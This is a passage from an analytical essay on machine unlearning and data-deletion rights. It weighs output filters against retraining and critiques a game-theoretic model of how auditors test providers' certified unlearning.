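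A provider can prove that it ran gradient ascent without showing that gradient ascent removed anything. Proof that a document was shredded is more convincing because everyone knows what a shredder does to paper. An audited procedure is therefore persuasive only if there is independent evidence that the procedure works, and full retraining is the clearest case. Hutson and colleagues warn more generally against treating privacy as a technical or procedural matter that engineers can settle in advance, when it is a continuing obligation.

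### Suppression is enough when the harm is disclosure

Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a guarantee about a model's outputs to one about its resemblance to a retrained model. CNIL accepts filters as a fallback, and the EDPB's draft on web scraping gives them a central role for sensitive data that developers collect by accident. If Berg's only worry is that strangers will learn where she was born, a filter that reliably prevents this meets her need, and the provider can deploy it within days.

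Grasshoff and colleagues object that output filters leave the data in the model and that people have repeatedly got around them. They doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure. CNIL warns that a blacklist of people who have objected may itself reveal who is on it by changing the pattern of the chatbot's answers. Suppression also doesn't help someone who objects to their data being used at all, even if no one ever sees it.

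Hutson and colleagues would match remedies to the seriousness of the harm, combining exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests with filters for everyday use. CNIL's guidance suggests a workable version for Berg, in which the provider could filter the birthplace now and leave her documents out the next time it retrains. This seems the most reasonable answer for a birthplace, provided that the provider tells her in its letter which of the two steps it has taken. It would be much less satisfactory if the provider had already published the weights.

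### Enforcing deletion with imperfect tests

All four positions depend on somebody checking, and a provider may unlearn less thoroughly if it expects the checks to miss things. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game between a provider and an auditor:

1. The provider chooses ε. A smaller ε means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. The loss is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the data that people want deleted and G depends on the model.
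2. Without seeing that choice, the auditor chooses m, the number of tests to run, each at a cost c.
3. If the model fails any test, the provider pays a fine p and must unlearn again to a minimum standard, ε₀.

The chance of detection comes from the definition of certified unlearning, which limits how well any test can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Ignoring false alarms and δ, one test misses with a probability of at least e^(−ε). Lin and colleagues assume that each test reaches this limit and that the tests are independent, which gives

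chance of detection = 1 − e^(−mε).

By this formula, one test at ε = 1 catches the provider 63% of the time and three tests catch it 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, three tests catch it only 26% of the time.

The auditor wants a low ε but also wants the income from fines to exceed the cost of testing. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. At this equilibrium, the auditor always does some testing and the provider never completely ignores requests. Higher fines improve unlearning, but with diminishing returns. In the simulations, the benefit levelled off once the fine was about twice the cost of a test.

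Lin and colleagues find that the auditor may do best to test less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough unlearning more costly, so the provider does it less thoroughly, which is easier to detect. If the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, the auditor's best response to ε = 1 is about three tests. At ε = 5, when unlearning is less thorough, it is about one test, and the chance of detection still rises from 95% to 99%. The result holds only when fines and the number of requests are both high. Lin and colleagues suggest that it fits China, where rules from 2025 reduced the frequency of audits, while some EU countries increased theirs. But a comparison of two regions is weak evidence, and audit rules can change for many other reasons.

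They also find that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests in advance. In simulations, this raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the provider's by up to 41%. But the auditor's payoff includes fines. If the auditor gives enough weight to income, announcing the number leads to fewer tests and weaker unlearning, which doesn't help Berg.

Some assumptions are hard to reconcile with the law. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data, but the GDPR requires the provider to show that it did. The fine also applies whenever a model fails a test, even if the model meets the minimum standard. In the simulations, that standard is ε₀ = 0.1, a value Lin and colleagues chose themselves. By their formula, a provider that met it exactly would still fail a three-test audit 26% of the time. False alarms make a zero-tolerance rule even harsher. If each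 test had a 5% false-alarm rate, a provider that had fully retrained its model would fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time.

The simulations use a simple classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. They also assume that the auditor knows how much accuracy the provider loses by unlearning, which a regulator would struggle to find out for a chatbot.

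The detection formula is also too optimistic. Lin and colleagues derive it from one of the certificate's two inequalities, but the other is stricter when false alarms are rare. At ε = 1, an auditor who keeps the overall false-alarm rate to 5% must miss at least 86% of the time, while the formula gives a miss rate of 37% for one test and 5% for three. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may make the same errors. But the certificate's limit applies even to an auditor who can examine every weight, so no number of tests on one model can bring the miss rate below 86%. An auditor who tested a freshly unlearned model each time could do better, but a regulator handling Berg's complaint has only the one model that answers questions about her.
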